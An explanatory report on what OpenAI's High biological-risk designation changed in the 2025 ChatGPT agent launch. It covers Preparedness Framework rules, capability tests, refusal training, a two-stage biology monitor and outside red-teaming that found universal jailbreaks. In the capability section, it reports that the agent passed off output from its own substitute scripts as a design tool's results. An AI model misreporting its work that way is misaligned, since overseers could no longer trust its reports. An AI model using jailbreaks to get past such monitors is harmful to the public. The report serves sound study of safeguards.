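# What the High biological designation changed in the July 2025 launch of ChatGPT agent

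## ChatGPT agent, the High designation and how to tell what it changed

ChatGPT agent was a mode of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, that could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks online for its user. OpenAI released it to paying subscribers on 17 July 2025 and has since withdrawn it. OpenAI treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry. High is a level in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Fortune (2025) reported the day after the launch that the agent was the first OpenAI product with that classification.

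The agent also launched with many restrictions. It refused to give detailed help with some biology, automated monitors checked its traffic, and OpenAI could ban users who sought weapons advice. Certain websites were off limits. Free users did not get access, and subscribers in much of Europe had to wait. Several of these restrictions look like results of the High biological designation, but a company would have other reasons to place some of them on any product that can act on live websites.

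### What the product was

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the launch, describes the underlying model as part of the same family as o3, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. The agent combined two earlier products. Operator, released in January 2025, used a remote browser by scrolling, clicking and typing. Deep research, released in February 2025, gathered material from many web sources and wrote long reports.

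OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), explains that Operator could not analyse a subject in depth and that deep research, unlike Operator, could not use a site's controls or reach pages behind a login. OpenAI had also noticed that many of the jobs people gave to Operator suited deep research better.

The combined product had a visual browser, which operated websites through their graphical interface, a text browser for reading and simpler queries, and a terminal for running code, with limited network access. Connectors gave the agent read-only access to the user's own apps, such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub. To have it act on one of those services, the user had to take over the browser and log in. All of this ran on one virtual computer, so the agent could carry work from one tool to another. For example, it could open a page in the text browser, download a file,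 process it in the terminal and inspect the result in the visual browser. The user could interrupt or stop the agent at any point.

Combining the tools made the system much better at finding information. OpenAI reported that it scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, the company's test of locating obscure information on the web, 17.4 percentage points above deep research. Skill at collecting scattered facts was also part of the biological assessment.

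On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, a tool for office tasks. *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related* (Bonifacic, 2026) described it as the company's long-awaited "super app". OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page now states that the agent is no longer available and directs people to ChatGPT Work for longer, multi-step jobs.

### What the Framework required

Version 2 of the policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dates from 15 April 2025, three months before the launch. It covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability that could lead to such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's announcement, *Our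 updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes High as a capability that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical as one that could open unprecedented routes.

For biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Most of the words in that definition do some work:

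- "Counterfactual" means compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Help that a rival chatbot of 2025 would also have given therefore still counts.
- A "novice" is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the threshold does not concern people with no training at all.
- "Known" leaves out new pathogens. Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat falls under Critical, where OpenAI undertook to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

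The Framework puts biology and chemistry in a single category. OpenAI tests mainly for biology, which it considers the more severe danger, and uses the results to judge both. It designated the agent High as a precaution, without claiming to have shown that the model met the definition.

A High finding in this category requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse that meet its High standard before it releases the model outside the company. It must also have security controls that meet a High standard. These apply to the company's own systems and include strict limits on which employees can access the model, multi-factor authentication, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. They are mainly meant to prevent unauthorized access to the model and the infrastructure around it. Subscribers would hardly notice them, so any effect of the designation that users could see would have to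 come from the misuse safeguards. OpenAI also promised to publish information about the safeguards on any model beyond the High threshold, which helps explain why the agent's system card covers biology in such detail.

Under the Framework, OpenAI can make three kinds of claim to show that its misuse safeguards are good enough. Robustness means that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, for instance because it refuses and its refusals withstand attempts to trick it. Usage monitoring means that if the model does help, automated systems and human reviewers will stop or catch the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. Trust-based access means that the people who can use the model will not use it in the dangerous way. OpenAI has to show that one or more of these claims covers every plausible known route to severe harm.

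OpenAI based its public case for releasing the agent on robustness, enforcement and "access control". It used "access control" to mean security measures against theft of a "helpful-only" version of the model (one without the usual training to refuse), not the selection of trustworthy customers. OpenAI was planning a separate programme for vetted biologists, but its argument for releasing the agent to ordinary subscribers did not depend on who they were, which is evidence against reading the paid tiers as a biosecurity measure.

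Under the Framework, staff identify the ways a particular deployment could lead to harm, choose safeguards for each, and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. The Framework does not list features that a High model must have, and it does not prescribe a subscription tier, a region or a rule about browsing. An appendix gives examples of safeguards, including refusal training, identity checks, staged release and rate limits, which OpenAI warned "should not be construed as a definitive checklist". The appendix also includes limits on internet and tool access, but as protection against a misaligned model, one that causes harm of its own accord. The High threshold for biology does not by itself require that set of safeguards.

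Some critics thought this left too much open. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the newsletter AI Lab Watch called version 2 clearly better than version 1 but objected that its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This is a fair reading of the text. OpenAI must choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, but the overall standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and the company judges what is sufficient. Two quite different products could therefore both have complied, so nobody can work out from the policy alone what the agent should have looked like.

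OpenAI makes these judgments internally, in stages. Staff first run capability evaluations and submit the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company. SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, and may consider all the available evidence, not only the scores. If the model has crossed one, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report, and SAG assesses whether those protections reduce the risk enough. SAG can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose different conditions.

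SAG only makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership, which the Framework defines as the chief executive or their designee, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints SAG's members and can decide without SAG's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. OpenAI says SAG recommended treating the agent's release as High and later found the safeguards sufficient.

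Part of this process would have happened without a High finding. The Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, and OpenAI had already published results of such testing for Operator and deep research. So the designation is not the main reason the agent's system card includes biological evaluations. The designation also required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before release.

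The policy has outlasted ChatGPT agent. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was rewriting it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Version 2 is the relevant text for the July 2025 launch.

### What OpenAI said a High finding could mean

A month before the launch, OpenAI indicated what outsiders might see after a High finding. In a footnote to *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), a post of 18 June, the company wrote that its review of high-risk launches could lead to a later release, a narrower group of users or the loss of some features, "even if it disappoints users".

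The footnote then specifies that, for a model with High capability in biology, the process would mean putting in place safeguards sufficient to prevent users from gaining expert capabilities. OpenAI therefore committed to these safeguards, but presented delay, limited access and disabled features only as possibilities.

An outsider can look for signs of all three possibilities in the July 2025 release date, the list of plans and countries, and what the agent could and could not do on the web. But companies also delay products because they are unfinished, sell new features to paying customers first, and switch off functions that attackers could exploit, so further evidence is needed to connect a restriction with biology.

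### A test for each feature

Three questions supply most of that evidence:

1. What reason did OpenAI give for the feature?
2. Did the feature exist on OpenAI products below High?
3. Did it persist on later products that OpenAI treated as High?

The system card helps answer the first question because OpenAI grouped its safeguards by purpose. One part covers risks that come with the product, such as mistakes by the agent and prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page or file to turn the agent against its user. Another covers "Safeguards for High Biological and Chemical Risk". A feature's placement is good evidence of OpenAI's stated reason for including it. The system card is still the company's own account, and OpenAI described the biology part as a public summary of an internal report that leaves out details that might help attackers.

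Operator and deep research, which the agent absorbed, and o3, a closely related model, are the natural comparisons for the second question. OpenAI wrote in the April Framework that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology. If Operator already had a restriction, the agent's designation cannot have introduced it.

A restriction's absence from Operator is weaker evidence of what the High designation changed than its presence there would be. The agent also had a terminal, could use more tools at once and was released to a wider public than Operator's research preview, and any of these could account for a new restriction.

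A biology safeguard can predate the High designation and still exist because OpenAI expected a model to reach High. Under the Framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. In June, OpenAI reported that it had already rolled out initial versions of its biology protections on many current models, including o3, which remained below High.

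GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an early case for the third question. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was treating gpt-5-thinking, the release's reasoning model, as High in biology and chemistry, "similarly to ChatGPT agent". GPT-5 was a general release of ChatGPT's main models, so a restriction common to both launches probably did not come from the risks of clicking through websites. If GPT-5 lacked one of the agent's restrictions, OpenAI did not think every High model needed it. A restriction's persistence is, on its own, weak evidence that the High designation caused it, since companies also keep features out of habit or because they work well.

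The answers lead to one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | What the evidence looks like |
|---|---|
| Added because of the designation | OpenAI gave biological risk as the reason, products below High lacked the feature, and later High products had it or a close equivalent |
| Already in use but made a condition of release | OpenAI gave biological risk as the reason, but a version of the feature already ran on products below High |
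| Standard for agents | OpenAI gave a reason that applies to any system acting on the web, or Operator or deep research already worked the same way |
| Unexplained | OpenAI gave no reason, or gave one too vague to use, and the comparisons do not settle the matter |

The second verdict is defensible, though it may look like a way of avoiding a choice. While o3 was below High, OpenAI kept its biology safeguards as a precaution and could have relaxed them without breaching the Framework's rule on High models. Once the company treated the agent as High, its own policy forbade releasing it without sufficient safeguards. The safeguard software might be much the same in both cases, but removing it would have broken that rule only for the agent.

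Companies seldom explain why they release a feature to one group of customers before another, so "unexplained" does not imply concealment here. Leaving the reason blank is better than guessing at a motive.

None of this proves what the designation changed. A proper experiment would compare two versions of the agent that differed only in the designation, but OpenAI never launched the agent without it. Operator can serve as a substitute for comparison, but the model, the tools, the audience and the designation all changed between the two products. The effect of the improved model is especially hard to separate from that of the designation, because the improvement contributed to OpenAI's decision to apply the designation and might have made the company more careful anyway. A single feature can also serve two purposes when OpenAI has named only one.

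The verdicts are strongest where the stated reason agrees with the comparisons to both the earlier Operator and the later GPT-5. The verdict on the release date is the weakest because neither comparison is possible.

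## Why OpenAI applied the designation and whether it delayed the launch

In OpenAI's tests, ChatGPT agent was modestly better than o3 at biology, mainly on tasks that involve searching scattered literature. The tests did not establish that the agent could help a novice create a biological threat. OpenAI treated the agent as High because its earlier models were already close to the threshold and it thought that small gains were adding up. By then the company had been working on biology safeguards for more than a year, and nothing in its system card indicates that the designation delayed the launch.

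### What the biological tests found

Four of the tests also appear in the system card that OpenAI issued for o3 and the smaller o4-mini in April 2025, so they allow a fairly direct comparison. OpenAI reported these results for the agent:

| Test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Written answers on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release | Above 20% at every stage, like o3 with browsing |
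| Virology troubleshooting | 350 unpublished questions about laboratory problems, using text and images | No higher than earlier models, all of which beat the average human score of 40% |
| Open-ended protocol questions | 108 laboratory protocols containing a serious error, which the model had to correct | The highest of any model, but below the median expert (42%) and the expert consensus (54%) |
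| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people usually pick up in the laboratory or from colleagues | Above the 80th percentile of PhD experts (63%), but below the expert consensus (80%) |

OpenAI reported a clear lead for the agent on only one of the four tests, the protocol test. For this test, the company removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions in an existing dataset, which made the questions harder and more realistic. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience supplied the expert scores.

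In April, OpenAI had reported a score of 43% on this test for a helpful-only version of o3 with browsing, one point above the median expert. In July, it reported a lower score for the same version after doing more to exclude answers that the model could have looked up online. The agent's lead is over this corrected score, so someone who compared the two system cards without noticing the correction would conclude that o3 had done better than the agent.

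OpenAI also had eight outside testers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, check whether a helpful-only version of the agent could answer "hard" questions, meaning those o3 had answered correctly in no more than three of ten attempts. The testers added easier questions as controls. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, the agent got the ten controls right and failed the 15 hard questions, much as o3 had.

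The agent did better on World-Class Biology, a set of questions that SecureBio designed so that only a few scientists could answer them. The testers picked ten that depend on a thorough literature search, for example because the answer appears in a single publication. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

This is the clearest gain over o3 in the biological evaluations, but it comes from only ten questions. SecureBio chose questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any model that makes different mistakes. However, the testers chose the hard virology questions in a similar way and found no improvement there, so selection probably does not explain the whole gain.

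Deep research would have been a better comparison. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), it already ran on an early version of o3 optimised for browsing. OpenAI gave no World-Class Biology score for deep research, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was new to the agent.

Two further SecureBio tests, on dangerous human pathogens and on molecular biology, are of little use because the agent apparently stopped searching at length during testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It scored below o3.

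The agent's results on practical computer tasks were mixed. It almost always succeeded at writing code to design DNA fragments. It partly completed a task about obtaining a pathogen, and got past an error that had commonly stopped earlier models. It could not run a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's. SecureBio had seen o3 do the same.

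Two SecureBio virologists then spent about ten hours probing the agent by hand. They found that its citations were more accurate than those of earlier models and that it could handle background reading, experimental design and practical help in a single request. Overall, SecureBio judged that the agent performed at roughly o3's level, except on tasks that benefited from gathering and analysing several sources. On those tasks, it thought the agent had some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

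OpenAI separately asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of one to ten. The agent approached the level of a subject-matter expert when retrieving protocols and troubleshooting, but did worse when it had to act, partly because of incomplete responses and technical glitches.

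The seven experts thought the agent would be most useful to graduate students and to researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience. It might reduce days of research to minutes for them. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skills and judgment, and the agent's mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months.

This evidence puts the agent close to the High threshold but doesn't show that it had crossed it. The undergraduate is closer than the graduate student to the Framework's definition of a novice. The experts warned about a resourceful novice who was willing to persist, but they were giving opinions after a few hours of use, and none of the capability evaluations had novices attempt laboratory work.

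To assess the model against the Critical threshold, specialists from Signature Science, which works on national security and the life sciences, tested whether it could help design new biological threats. The model summarised the published literature well, but the specialists found no significant help beyond existing resources and rated none of its attempts Critical.

### Why OpenAI treated the agent as High

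OpenAI's explanation depends on its conclusions about earlier models. In the February 2025 deep research system card, the company warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and it repeated the warning in April. It had found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but considered the risk limited because such people already have the expertise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decided that o3 was below High. The company expected a model to reach High "in the near future" and was increasing its investment in safeguards.

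In July, OpenAI justified its precaution by arguing that each recent improvement might look minor alone, but that such improvements could together take a model over the threshold.

If a company only checks whether each model is much more dangerous than the last, it may never find a large increase, even as the models become far more capable over several releases. In biology, a small improvement over o3 was enough for OpenAI to treat the agent as High, because it believed o3 was already near the High threshold. OpenAI also found the agent comparable to o3 in cybersecurity, but left it below High in that area.

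Two OpenAI employees publicly defended the decision. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*, quoted one of them, Boaz Barak of the technical staff. Barak argued that materials are less of an obstacle to biological weapons than to nuclear ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill. He said an agent without safeguards could narrow the knowledge gap. He could not say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but he thought releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible."

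His colleague Keren Gu described High as a risk-based classification that can apply even when the risk is uncertain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted her statement in *GPT Agent Is Standing By* (2025) and agreed with using safeguards when they might be necessary, without waiting for proof. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called the classification a significant step that prioritised safety and security.

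The newsletter AI Lab Watch was less satisfied. In *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* (2025), it noted that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. It complained that OpenAI had never explained why o3 was below High, but did not conclude that the agent should have been below High too. It pointed out that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. It also found it very unclear how OpenAI translated test results into risk, or what results would concern the company.

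Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, a newsletter issue published the day after the launch, gave more weight to the differences between the agent and earlier models. It cited the results on World-Class Biology and the pathogen task as signs that the agent posed a greater risk, but acknowledged that the agent performed similarly to o3 on other tests.

OpenAI's precautionary argument answers only part of AI Lab Watch's criticism. It explains why a company might act before it has proof, and why a modest gain could be the last one needed, but not why OpenAI drew the line between o3 and the agent. The same uncertainty would have justified treating o3 as High in April, when OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of that level. The Framework calls for "indicative thresholds" for automated tests, which are scores that would suggest a model had reached a capability level.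 OpenAI gave none for biology in the agent's system card, so readers cannot check how close o3 came or whether the agent passed a threshold that o3 missed.

OpenAI gave the same precautionary reason for treating gpt-5-thinking as High in August, so it did not think the reason applied only to browsing agents.

### What the comparison with o3 means for cause and effect

Because ChatGPT agent's measured capabilities were similar to o3's, a large difference in how OpenAI handled biological risk would more likely come from the designation than from a better model.

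The designation clearly changed at least one procedure, since OpenAI had to write a Safeguards Report for the agent, which it had not had to do for o3. Gu described a similar practical change. She wrote that before a model reached High, the Preparedness team's work was to analyse capabilities and plan safeguards, but that for the agent and more capable later models the safeguards had become "an operational requirement".

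Similar scores do not prove equal ability, particularly on tests that no longer separate strong models well. OpenAI had said in April that its long-form questions were approaching that point. The company had also put early biology protections on o3, so the two models' safeguards differed less than their labels might suggest.

The argument also applies only to restrictions aimed at biology. Similar scores on a virology test do little to explain why OpenAI limited the agent's terminal or its actions on websites.

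### The security requirement

The security controls required at High matter because a thief could run the model without OpenAI's monitors and account bans. OpenAI must have these controls in place while it develops a High model, but it doesn't need the misuse safeguards until release.

The policy's wording is also firmer on security than on misuse, since OpenAI writes that it "will require" the security practices but lists the misuse safeguards only as examples. The security practices include access limits, monitoring, audits, encryption, separation between parts of the network, vetting of suppliers and regular attempts by testers to break in. More than one person should approve changes to critical infrastructure. OpenAI also promised to publish a summary of the main findings of its security audits.

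OpenAI disclosed little about how it met these requirements for the agent. In a short passage of the system card, it wrote that it protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) through access control, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data, and monitoring. It also mentioned internal teams that detect attacks, gather threat intelligence, and manage insider risks. It did not state that these measures met the High standard, and it gave no audit results.

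Much of the passage repeats, almost word for word, what OpenAI wrote in June, before it had released any model designated High. An outsider therefore cannot identify any security measure that OpenAI added for the agent.

AI Lab Watch dismissed the disclosure as "one vacuous paragraph on security". The newsletter said OpenAI probably believed it was meeting its High standard, but had not made clear whether the High capability safeguards it said it had activated included security. It added that the standard was so vague that outsiders could hardly disprove a claim to have met it.

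*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the policy more broadly. Although the security requirement is firmly worded, in practice it leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, because most of the listed practices are general principles and the company's leadership can accept whatever risk remains.

OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, since a full description of its defences would help attackers. But this doesn't justify leaving out whether the company had met its own standard, because a statement that it had, or that an outside auditor had checked, would give an attacker little help. The omission matters because protection against theft was part of OpenAI's case for releasing the agent.

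On the available evidence, the security controls were already in use and the designation made them a condition of release. OpenAI may also have strengthened them privately, but it published nothing to confirm this.

### Whether the designation delayed the launch

On 18 June, after warnings in the deep research and o3 system cards, OpenAI publicly wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level. OpenAI gave Axios no exact timeframe for the first such launch. ChatGPT agent came out 29 days after the 18 June statement.

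OpenAI began work on the safeguards before June, so it did not have to design and test them from scratch in four weeks. It said the agent's protections built on more than a year of work on biological and chemical risk, and that running early versions on models such as o3 had helped it improve the technical systems and fix problems in its human review process. Before the agent was ready, the UK government's AI Security Institute had also begun testing by attacking an earlier version of the protections on o3.

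All this shows that OpenAI prepared in advance, but not that it held back a finished product until the safeguards were ready. If anything, early preparation makes a delay less likely, because a company with most of the protections already in place has less left to do when a model reaches the threshold.

There is no direct evidence of a delay. OpenAI did not mention a changed date in the June post or the system card, and neither did Barak or Gu in their published remarks about the launch. The accounts by Nolan, Transformer and AI Lab Watch do not report a delay either.

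At about the same time, OpenAI publicly postponed its open-weight model, whose weights anyone would be able to download. Transformer reported in its issue on the agent that OpenAI said it needed time for additional safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. This makes OpenAI's silence about any delay to the agent slightly stronger evidence that there was none. But a company has to explain itself when it misses a date that people expect, and OpenAI had given Axios no date for its first High model. It could have moved an internal deadline by several weeks without anyone outside noticing.

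OpenAI did not say whether testing the safeguards delayed the launch. The AI Security Institute went through four rounds of finding weaknesses and waiting for OpenAI to patch them, and another outside group, FAR.AI, spent two weeks on its tests. This work could have determined the release date if everything else was ready, but it could equally have taken place while engineers were still working on the browser, the terminal and the rest of the product.

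Product work and competition could explain the July launch date without the biological designation. Nolan reported that OpenAI had merged its Operator and deep research teams to build the agent, and that the launch followed similar releases by Google and Anthropic. Combining two products takes time, while competitors' releases give a company a reason to hurry.

The readiness of the safeguards may also have influenced the designation. OpenAI might have found it easier to call a model High in July, when it had tested safeguards, than in April, when it would have had to finish them before releasing o3. That would help explain why OpenAI treated two models with similar scores differently, and why no delay is visible. However, no source reports that OpenAI reasoned this way, and the agent's better results on literature searches could also explain the different treatment.

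There is also no evidence that OpenAI had to wait for SAG to find the safeguards sufficient, so the timing of the 17 July launch is unexplained. Plus and Team subscribers' wait for access came after the launch and is a separate matter.

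## Biology refusals and automated monitoring

To meet the High standard against misuse, OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to withhold detailed help with risky biology and ran automated checks on all of its traffic. The company described both measures in the section of its system card on High biological and chemical risk. Early versions of both already ran on o3, but OpenAI appears to have tightened them for the agent.

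OpenAI's safeguards also mattered more than before. AI Lab Watch called them "load-bearing" for the first time, because the company was now arguing that a model was safe thanks to its protections, not just because it lacked dangerous abilities.

### How OpenAI divided up biology

OpenAI began with a threat model, an account of who might misuse the agent and how. It covered the novices described in the definition of High, as well as experts who might use the agent to create, modify or deploy known threats. Specialists who advised OpenAI had raised the concern about experts, and the company says it addressed that concern before the launch.

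OpenAI worked with these specialists to map the stages by which someone might turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon. It looked for steps where failure would stop or badly delay an attacker and where AI could help a lot. It concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months, so one leaked answer would do limited damage. OpenAI therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many harmful requests and could help an attacker at every stage.

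It also sorted biological content into categories, which both the training and the automated checks used. Two of the three main categories concern dual-use biology, meaning knowledge or help that is useful for legitimate research but could also contribute to a weapon.

| Category | What it covers | What OpenAI trained the model to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help linked to real weapons work and unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as evading the checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Refuse |
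| High-risk dual-use biology | Help that makes a meaningful difference to designing, modifying, growing, stabilising or deploying a self-replicating biological agent | Withhold detailed, actionable help |
| Low-risk dual-use biology | General explanations that would not directly enable anyone to run experiments or obtain materials | Answer in general terms |

OpenAI stated only two rules for the model: it must refuse all requests for weaponization help, and it must never give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. These rules still allow general explanations.

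The risk category of a biology request depends more on its practical detail than on the user's purpose. An overview of how laboratories grow viruses would be low-risk, while working instructions for growing one would be high-risk. OpenAI acknowledged that high-risk dual-use biology includes work on vaccines and medicines, so it deliberately withheld help from some legitimate researchers. This is a sensible rule for a product with a large public audience, since the model cannot verify that someone who mentions a vaccine is developing one.

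A year later, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proposed a similar three-part scheme for testing models. Under this scheme, models should refuse to give general users the most dangerous material, reserve sensitive research methods for verified scientists, and always answer ordinary biology questions. The similarity is not independent support for OpenAI's categories, because the researchers work at SecureBio, whose experts had helped review OpenAI's threat model. One useful difference is that their scheme covers harmless general questions about dangerous subjects, which they think a model should never refuse. OpenAI's two rules do not guarantee that such questions will be answered.

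OpenAI published only what it considered the most important parts of its taxonomy. It described no equivalent categories or monitor for chemistry, although the designation covers both fields. It may have these but have left them out of the public summary.

### Following one question through the monitor

Suppose a graduate student works with a weakened virus strain used in a vaccine. Her cultures produce too little virus, so she asks ChatGPT agent to search the literature and suggest a fix. Her purpose is harmless, but a detailed answer would fall in the high-risk category because it would give practical help with growing a self-replicating biological agent.

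Her message first goes to a fast classifier, which only determines whether it concerns biology. It does, so the system passes it to a second stage, a reasoning model that checks it against OpenAI's taxonomy. If she had asked about train times, the check should have ended with the classifier. OpenAI presumably used two stages because a reasoning model is too slow and expensive to run on every message.

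When the agent starts searching, the system also scans its external tool calls, which are the instructions it sends to its browser and other tools. Unlike a chatbot working only from memory, an agent could use these tools to do something harmful without putting anything harmful in its final answer. OpenAI's expert testers, for example, had asked the agent to download genomes and operate biological design software.

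The system also scans the agent's draft answer. If the draft explains in general terms why virus yields can fall, the reasoning model should place it in the low-risk category and let the student see it. If the draft contains specific changes to her protocol, the model should block it, even though she has a good reason to want them. The agent's own training should have kept such detail out of the draft, and the monitor is there for cases where that training fails.

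OpenAI acknowledged that users watching the agent work might briefly see prohibited information before the system blocks it, either in a summary of the agent's reasoning or in a record of its actions. The company thought such fragments were unlikely to contain enough detail to cause harm. Flagged content can also lead to human review and a ban.

### What OpenAI's scores mean

OpenAI tested the refusal training without the monitor on two sets of prompts. Testers with biology PhDs wrote the first set while trying to get prohibited information. The second was a filtered sample resembling real traffic, mostly dual-use and weaponization requests. Each score is the share of responses that were safe, counting both refusals and suitably general answers.

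In the agent's system card, OpenAI compared it with o4-mini. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) later added scores for o3, the agent's closer relative.

| Model | Treated as High in biology? | Prompts from biology PhDs | Prompts resembling real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | No | 0.779 | 0.905 |
| o3 | No | 0.829 | 0.899 |
| ChatGPT agent | Yes | 0.879 | 0.969 |
| gpt-5-thinking | Yes | 0.921 | 0.957 |

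On the PhDs' prompts, the agent gave unsafe responses about 12% of the time, compared with 17% for o3 and 22% for o4-mini. On the other set, the rate was about 3%, compared with roughly 10% for both earlier models. These rates reflect only the model's training, and the monitor might still have stopped the unsafe responses from reaching a user.

OpenAI reported the monitor's recall and precision. Recall is the share of the items the monitor should flag that it does flag, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct.

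The fast classifier had a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.737 on a sample representing ordinary traffic. For every 1,000 biology items, it would pass 960 to the reasoning model and miss 40, and it would also pass on about 343 items unrelated to biology. These false alarms do little harm because the reasoning model checks them again, but a biology item that the classifier misses isn't checked again at that point. OpenAI therefore set the classifier to catch at least 95% of biology content and accepted more false alarms.

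The reasoning model had a recall of 0.838 and a precision of 0.647 on OpenAI's deliberately difficult test set, in which biology experts had labelled every example. The set included successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the model had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk biology.

For every 1,000 items in such a set that the monitor should block, it would catch about 838 and miss 162. It would also block about 457 acceptable items, so more than a third of its blocks would be mistakes. OpenAI did not say how many acceptable items the set contained, so readers cannot calculate what share of them the monitor blocked.

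Multiplying the two recall figures, which gives about 80%, is not a valid way to estimate how much dangerous content the monitor catches. The figures come from different kinds of material, one representative and the other chosen for its difficulty. The errors may also be related, since a request disguised well enough to get past one stage may be more likely to get past the other. And the system checks each exchange at several points, so a harmful request that gets past one check may be caught at the next. Including the scores for refusal training would add a third set of prompts and make the result even less meaningful.

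The figures also don't describe ordinary use, because precision depends heavily on how common dangerous content is. OpenAI didn't publish that proportion for real traffic, but a hypothetical example shows the effect. If 100 of 100,000 biology items were dangerous, and a monitor caught 84 of them and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest, it would block 999 harmless items. Only about 8% of its blocks would be correct, even though 99% of the harmless items would get through. A precision of 0.647 on a difficult test is therefore a poor guide to how often a working biologist would have been blocked.

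### What outside testers found

OpenAI gave 16 testers with PhDs relevant to biosafety a version of the agent with its safety training and an early form of the monitor. They sent in 179 submissions, of which they considered 110 unsafe and flagged the other 69 as safe but worth a closer look. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk threshold. In each case, the company either fixed the problem before release or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. It did not say how many cases ended each way.

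The testers submitted only the conversations they thought worth reporting, so 16 out of 179 doesn't measure how often attacks succeed. The finished monitor might also have performed differently.

FAR.AI spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, which got past some but not all of the defences. It warned that the system relied heavily on one form of monitoring, which could become a single point of failure. Overall, it thought the agent was more resistant to biological jailbreaks than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

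The UK's AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI had given the institute confidential material, including the text of its policies, which made vulnerabilities easier to find than they would be for an ordinary attacker. OpenAI patched all seven and said it would share the updated system with the institute for further testing. The launch evidence therefore includes no result from the institute on the patched version. OpenAI also gave early access to an American government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but reported no separate findings from it.

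AI Lab Watch called the safeguards moderately robust and pointed out that, once OpenAI had patched the known vulnerabilities, outsiders could not tell how hard new ones would be to find. It thought the weakest part of OpenAI's case was the assumption that users could not persistently jailbreak the system.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 give a partial answer, because that release used the same monitoring models as the agent. Three weeks after the agent's launch, OpenAI reported that the AI Security Institute had found an attack on GPT-5 that evaded every layer of protection. The company was patching it, and said that anyone developing the attack in practice would have triggered many flags and eventually been banned. GPT-5 is a different model, so the attack might not have worked on the agent. But it shows that another universal attack was still possible after seven had been fixed.

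Testers with less privileged access had less success against GPT-5. FAR.AI worked on it for 80 hours without finding an attack that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality output. On a testing platform run by Gray Swan, participants made 28,367 attempts and produced 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a rate of about 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of them. It attributed the other two to errors in its grading.

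The results suggest that the protections would have stopped most people but that a skilled team with inside information could get through. OpenAI's case therefore depended on blocking new attacks quickly. The company planned to look for them in live traffic, on social media and through a public bug bounty.

### Whether the agent helped novices

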